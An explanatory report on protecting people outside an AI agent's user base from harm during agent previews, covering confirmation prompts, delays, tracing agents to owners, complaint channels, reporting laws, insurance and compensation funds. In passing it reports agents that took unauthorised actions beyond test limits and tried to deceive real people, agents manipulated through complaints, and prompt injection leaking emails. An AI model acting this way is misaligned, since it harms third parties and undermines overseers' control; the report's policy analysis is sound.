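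For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agent products up to the end of 2025, including eight items about safety for each. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety items. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight items. For 21 agents, they found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI.

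Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so the Index measures what developers publish rather than how safe their products are. They invited every developer to correct its entry, but only four made substantive comments.

### Blocked sites and confirmations

A developer can block an agent from whole categories of website, as Anthropic did with financial sites in its browser pilot. The agent then can't do harm on those sites, whatever the user or an attacker tells it. But Anthropic chose categories that were risky for users, and a list meant to protect third parties might start with booking systems and public review sites. Blocking those would stop the agent from doing some of the tasks people most want it for, and the developer would learn nothing about how it handles them. Blocking websites also wouldn't protect the people a user corresponds with if the agent still had access to email.

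Confirmations are more selective, but developers have also designed these mostly around risks to users. Four browser agents in the Index asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Cancelling a stranger's place on a course doesn't harm the user, so it might not trigger such a prompt. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that permissions cover people as well as accounts. Access to a shared calendar, for example, doesn't give the user authority to cancel a colleague's meeting. They also want the prompt to state the exact effect. Andrew Bird would have learned far more from "This will cancel another customer's place" than from "Proceed?"

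Users spend time on these prompts for other people's benefit. Suppose a million users' agents each send 30 messages a day, one message in 10,000 would cost a stranger $50, and each prompt takes ten seconds to answer. Suppose also that users refuse 13.6% of the harmful messages, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused.

| | Confirm every message | Confirm the riskiest 1% |
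|---|---|---|
| Users' time per day | about 83,000 hours | about 830 hours |
| Harmful messages among those shown | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that users refuse | 13.6% | 17% |
| Harm prevented per day | about $20,000 | about $13,000 |
| Harm prevented per hour of users' time | about $0.25 | about $15 |

The right-hand column assumes that software can flag the riskiest messages and that these include half of the harmful ones. It uses the higher refusal rate that Anthropic measured early in a session, before habit set in. The other figures are invented. Even if strangers' losses count as much as users' time, asking users to confirm every message isn't worth the interruption, but asking them to confirm only the riskiest few may be.

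### Delays and reversible actions

Gmail lets people cancel a message for up to 30 seconds after they press "send". A developer could make its agent wait in the same way. If people are equally likely to notice a mistake at any moment, and take m hours on average, a delay of d hours catches this share of mistakes:

1 − e^(−d/m)

If users take an average of two hours to notice a mistake, a 30-second delay lets them catch 0.4% of mistakes, an hour 39% and eight hours 98%. A 30-second delay that suits a person who spots a typo at once is therefore almost useless for an agent whose user is away.

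The recipient of a message can't help before it arrives. Protecting bookings is more promising, because when an agent asks to cancel a place, the organiser's website could email the person who holds it and wait for an answer. The woman who lost her course place would have kept both the place and the use of her $200 flight. But the organiser would have to build this check, and customers who did want to cancel would have to wait.

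Some of an agent's actions can't be undone, and people can only repair their effects. Shi and DiFranzo point out that restoring an old version of a file doesn't recall the notifications that went out when it changed, and that a non-refundable ticket calls for compensation. They suggest that before releasing an agent, developers sort its actions by how reversible they are and require stronger checks for those that nobody can undo. Methods for undoing actions are most developed in programming agents, because programmers already keep old versions of their files.

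### Tracing an agent to its owner

A victim can see what an agent did but not whose it is. The company that hosts the model has records linked to accounts, but doesn't know which session caused the trouble. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
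2. That body puts a distinctive marker, such as an unusual reference code, in something the agent will read, and notes the time.
3. It asks the company hosting the model to search its records for the marker around that time.
4. The company finds matching sessions and the accounts behind them. It can then warn a user, suspend an account or hand over details through a legal process.

If the owner isn't trying to hide, a simple code works very well. The researchers recovered every code they planted in conversations and in the replies of test websites, although some agents' software removes such codes before the model reads them. For owners who might be hiding, the researchers combined subtler features, such as a message's topic and tone, but these also turn up in innocent sessions.

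| Test | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Innocent matches among 10,000 other sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |

The last column applies the error rates to a hypothetical number of sessions active at the time, and shows why Chocron and colleagues treat the result as a list of candidates for someone to review. A stricter setting for conversations would cut the 150 innocent matches to 20, but it found only 79% of the marked sessions. Determined owners can lower the success rate further, though their agents then tend to perform worse.

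Planting a marker works better for an agent that keeps harassing someone than for one that cancels a single booking and never returns. In the case of the booking, the organiser may not need to plant one, because any sufficiently long text can serve as the marker if the agent read it and no other session contained it at the time. A confirmation number from the organiser's own website might be enough.

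This method suits previews well because the developer usually hosts the model. The developer can't use it on an agent whose model runs on the owner's computer. The researchers tested the method on synthetic conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, so nobody yet knows how well it would work on a large company's live records.

Governments could at least make developers easier to find. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a discussion draft of Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, under which companies that provide agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission. Victims could use the register to find companies to ask, but they could not learn from it which company's agent had harmed them.

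### A complaint channel for people who aren't users

A preview agent could end each email with the developer's name, a reference number and the address of a complaints page. The fitter would enter the number and explain that he had wasted an afternoon. An employee of the developer would look up what the agent did, stop any further enquiries and decide whether the company owed him anything. Shi and DiFranzo recommend showing the affected person only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the company responsible and the available remedy. The fitter wouldn't need to see the user's other messages or know the user's name.

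The channel would also serve the preview's stated purpose, because the developer would hear about harm that its own users never notice. The cost looks modest. If a million users ran one session a day and one session in 10,000 led to a complaint, the company would receive 100 complaints a day. At half an hour each, seven employees could handle them. (These rates are invented.)

Some people would use complaints to manipulate the agent, as a researcher did in the experiment with six OpenClaw agents, so a person rather than the agent should decide what to offer in response.

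Developers already invite some outsiders to report problems. Eighteen of the 30 agents in the Index had a bug bounty or a similar programme. But those programmes are for security flaws, so they don't cover a fitter's complaint about a worthless quote.

EU law gives people affected by someone else's agent limited protection. Anyone may complain to a national regulator about a breach of the AI Act, but an agent can waste someone's time without breaching it. The Act also requires some organisations that use high-risk AI to plan for complaints as part of an impact assessment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that this requirement mainly covers uses such as judging creditworthiness, and that occasional assessments suit agents badly because their behaviour can change between them.

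Some victims would never receive a reference number because the developer has no way to contact them. When an agent cancels a stranger's booking, for example, only the organiser has her address. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts people whose accounts an agent changes among those affected, and treats identifying and notifying everyone affected as a difficult problem in its own right.

### Duties to report incidents

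California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they have 15 days to report, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if there is an imminent threat. Members of the public can also report incidents.

Most harm from previews falls far below the thresholds in California's SB 53. Reportable incidents mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a catastrophic risk starts at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. To reach a billion dollars, five million people would each have to lose a $200 flight in the same incident. The law didn't cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first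 AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Victims won't learn much from the reports that companies do file. The public can't obtain them through records requests, and legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The state's own reports on the incidents start in 2027. New York and Illinois have also passed laws with reporting duties for powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

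The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; major disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A leak of confidential emails might qualify as such a breach, but a lost flight booking wouldn't.

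Data protection law does more for the people harmed. An organisation that leaks personal data in the EU must tell those affected if the leak puts them at high risk. This duty is less certain to apply when an agent leaks the contents of one person's private inbox, because the law exempts purely personal activities.

None of these duties would create a record of small mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a voluntary, anonymous database for recording them, modelled on NASA's database of near misses reported by pilots and air traffic controllers. Disclosure would be compulsory only for severe incidents.

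### Insurance and compensation funds

Several companies already sell insurance for AI liability, with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. But Trout and colleagues argue that most of the risk from agents still falls under ordinary business policies that neither mention nor exclude it, so insurers haven't priced it. They also warn that three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could cause widespread losses at once. Trout works for a company that insures agents and would gain from a larger market.

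Legislators could make insurance compulsory. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to hold insurance or post a bond before certification. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a minimum level of cover, with premiums that rise with an agent's independence unless the developer adds safeguards.

Compulsory insurance would help people harmed by a developer that goes bankrupt. It would pay the woman who lost her $200 flight only what the developer legally owes her, which is probably nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that insurers can push developers to prevent harm only as far as the law makes developers liable for it.

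A compensation fund could pay people harmed by someone else's agent without anyone deciding who was at fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds considerable academic support for no-fault compensation where causes are hard to prove, but much less for a fund that the state pays for, since the public would bear the losses while companies kept the profits. A levy on developers avoids that problem. The US fund for vaccine injuries is financed in a similar way, by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents.

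For agents, the levy could be small. If, hypothetically, one session in 10,000 cost a stranger $200, two cents per session would cover the losses. A subscriber who ran 30 sessions a month would pay 60 cents, plus a share of the fund's running costs. A flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same, so each company's rate should depend on its record of claims. The fund would also have to guard against fraud, because a user and a friend could easily stage a cancelled booking.

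Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built a system that automatically pays users' valid claims (*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, 2026). A developer promises, for example, that its agent will email only the addresses on a list, and deposits money in advance. The software keeps a record of the agent's actions that nobody can alter without being detected. If a user files a claim, an independent verifier checks the record, and the user receives a fixed sum if the agent broke the promise. In tests, the system detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% when the agents kept better records. Its false-positive rate was about 7%.

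Only people registered for the session can claim the money. If the agent emails a stranger, the user can collect it and the stranger gets nothing. Developers could let affected outsiders claim too, but the outsiders would first have to find out that the promise existed.

### Independent review before a wider release

Before a developer expands an agent's release from 1,000 users to everyone, an independent board could review the pilot and decide whether the expansion may go ahead. Staufer and colleagues found documented outside testing for only three of the 30 agents. Outside testers can usually only advise the developer. A board with the power to block the release could require the developer to find out, for example, how many restaurants held tables for customers who never came.

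The board would still be working with thin evidence. Suppose 1,000 users run 30 sessions each and nobody reports any harm to a third party. By the earlier 3/p rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3/30,000, or one session in 10,000. A million users with one session a day could then harm up to 100 people daily. If only a share r of harms comes to light, the upper limit becomes

3 / (r × 30,000).

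If one harm in ten comes to light, the pilot's results would be consistent with up to 1,000 victims a day. A complaint channel that brought half of harms to light would lower that limit to 200 without adding users to the pilot. The board should therefore insist on the channel before the pilot starts.

Review takes time, and a rival without a board can release its own agent in the meantime. The reviewers' tests can also affect outsiders. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised actions beyond the limits of its tests in 19 of 122 cases, and that some had tried to deceive real people.

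### Conflicts between the protections

Tracing works only if the developer keeps records of what every user's agent has read, including messages from people who never chose the product. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the records that make an agent accountable are also a form of surveillance. In their example, someone must be able to audit a medical agent, but its records may contain intimate details about patients. They suggest layering the records so that each person sees only what they need, and storing routine data and evidence of incidents for different periods.

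The formula for delays can help set the storage period. If victims take ten days on average to discover that something went wrong, records kept for a week will still be there for half of them, and records kept for 30 days will still be there for 95%. Keeping everything for 90 days would help almost all the others, but it would triple the private data that a thief or a curious employee could read compared with 30 days.

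A compensation fund eases this conflict. It can pay the woman once the developer confirms, without naming the user, that one of its agents cancelled her place on the flight. The developer could then disclose users' identities only in cases of deliberate abuse. Mistaken matches would also do less damage, because an innocent user wouldn't lose an account over one.

Confirmation prompts create a more direct conflict between users and third parties. A user who is tired of the prompts can switch many of them off, and the third parties they protected have no say. A developer could stop users from switching off the few prompts that concern other people's bookings, or have a second model block actions that affect those bookings. Either measure would restrict paying customers to protect people who pay the developer nothing, and a competitor could advertise an agent without the restrictions.

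Labels create a similar problem, because the reference number that lets a recipient complain also lets a website refuse the agent. Developers that label their agents can therefore lose business to those that don't. A rule requiring all developers to use labels would prevent this.

### A preview with every protection and a preview with none

Suppose an unprotected preview would cost 1,000 strangers money. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that blocking sites prevents 10% of these losses, confirmations prevent 15% of the rest, and delays with notice prevent 40% of what remains. That leaves 459 victims. If 60% of them can show that the developer's agent was responsible, the fund pays 275 and the other 184 bear their own losses. Together, the protections would reduce the number of uncompensated victims by more than four fifths, although none of them works very well alone.

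Counting victims hides large differences between kinds of harm.

| What the agent does | With no protections | With all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels a stranger's place on a course | She loses the place and $200 | She gets a warning in time, or the fund pays her $200 |
| Books a hotel room for a guest who never comes | The owner loses a night's income | A label lets her ask for a deposit |
| Publishes an attack on a named person | The target can't find out who is responsible | A prompt may stop it, and tracing may find the owner, but copies survive |
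| Forwards confidential emails to an attacker | The correspondents may never know | The developer may be able to warn them, but the attacker still has the emails |
| Asks thirty fitters for quotes | Twenty-nine prepare quotes for a job they don't get | Much the same, unless the developer limits the number |

Money and warnings do least for the correspondents, so for them a developer's safeguards against prompt injection matter more than anything it offers afterwards.

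The fitters' problem needs a different remedy, because the user wants the quotes. Hua and colleagues' system can check promises to limit the number of actions an agent takes, so a developer could cap an agent at, for example, five unsolicited enquiries per task. The agent would then contact only five of the thirty fitters. A user who needed thirty quotes could still write the other twenty-five enquiries by hand.
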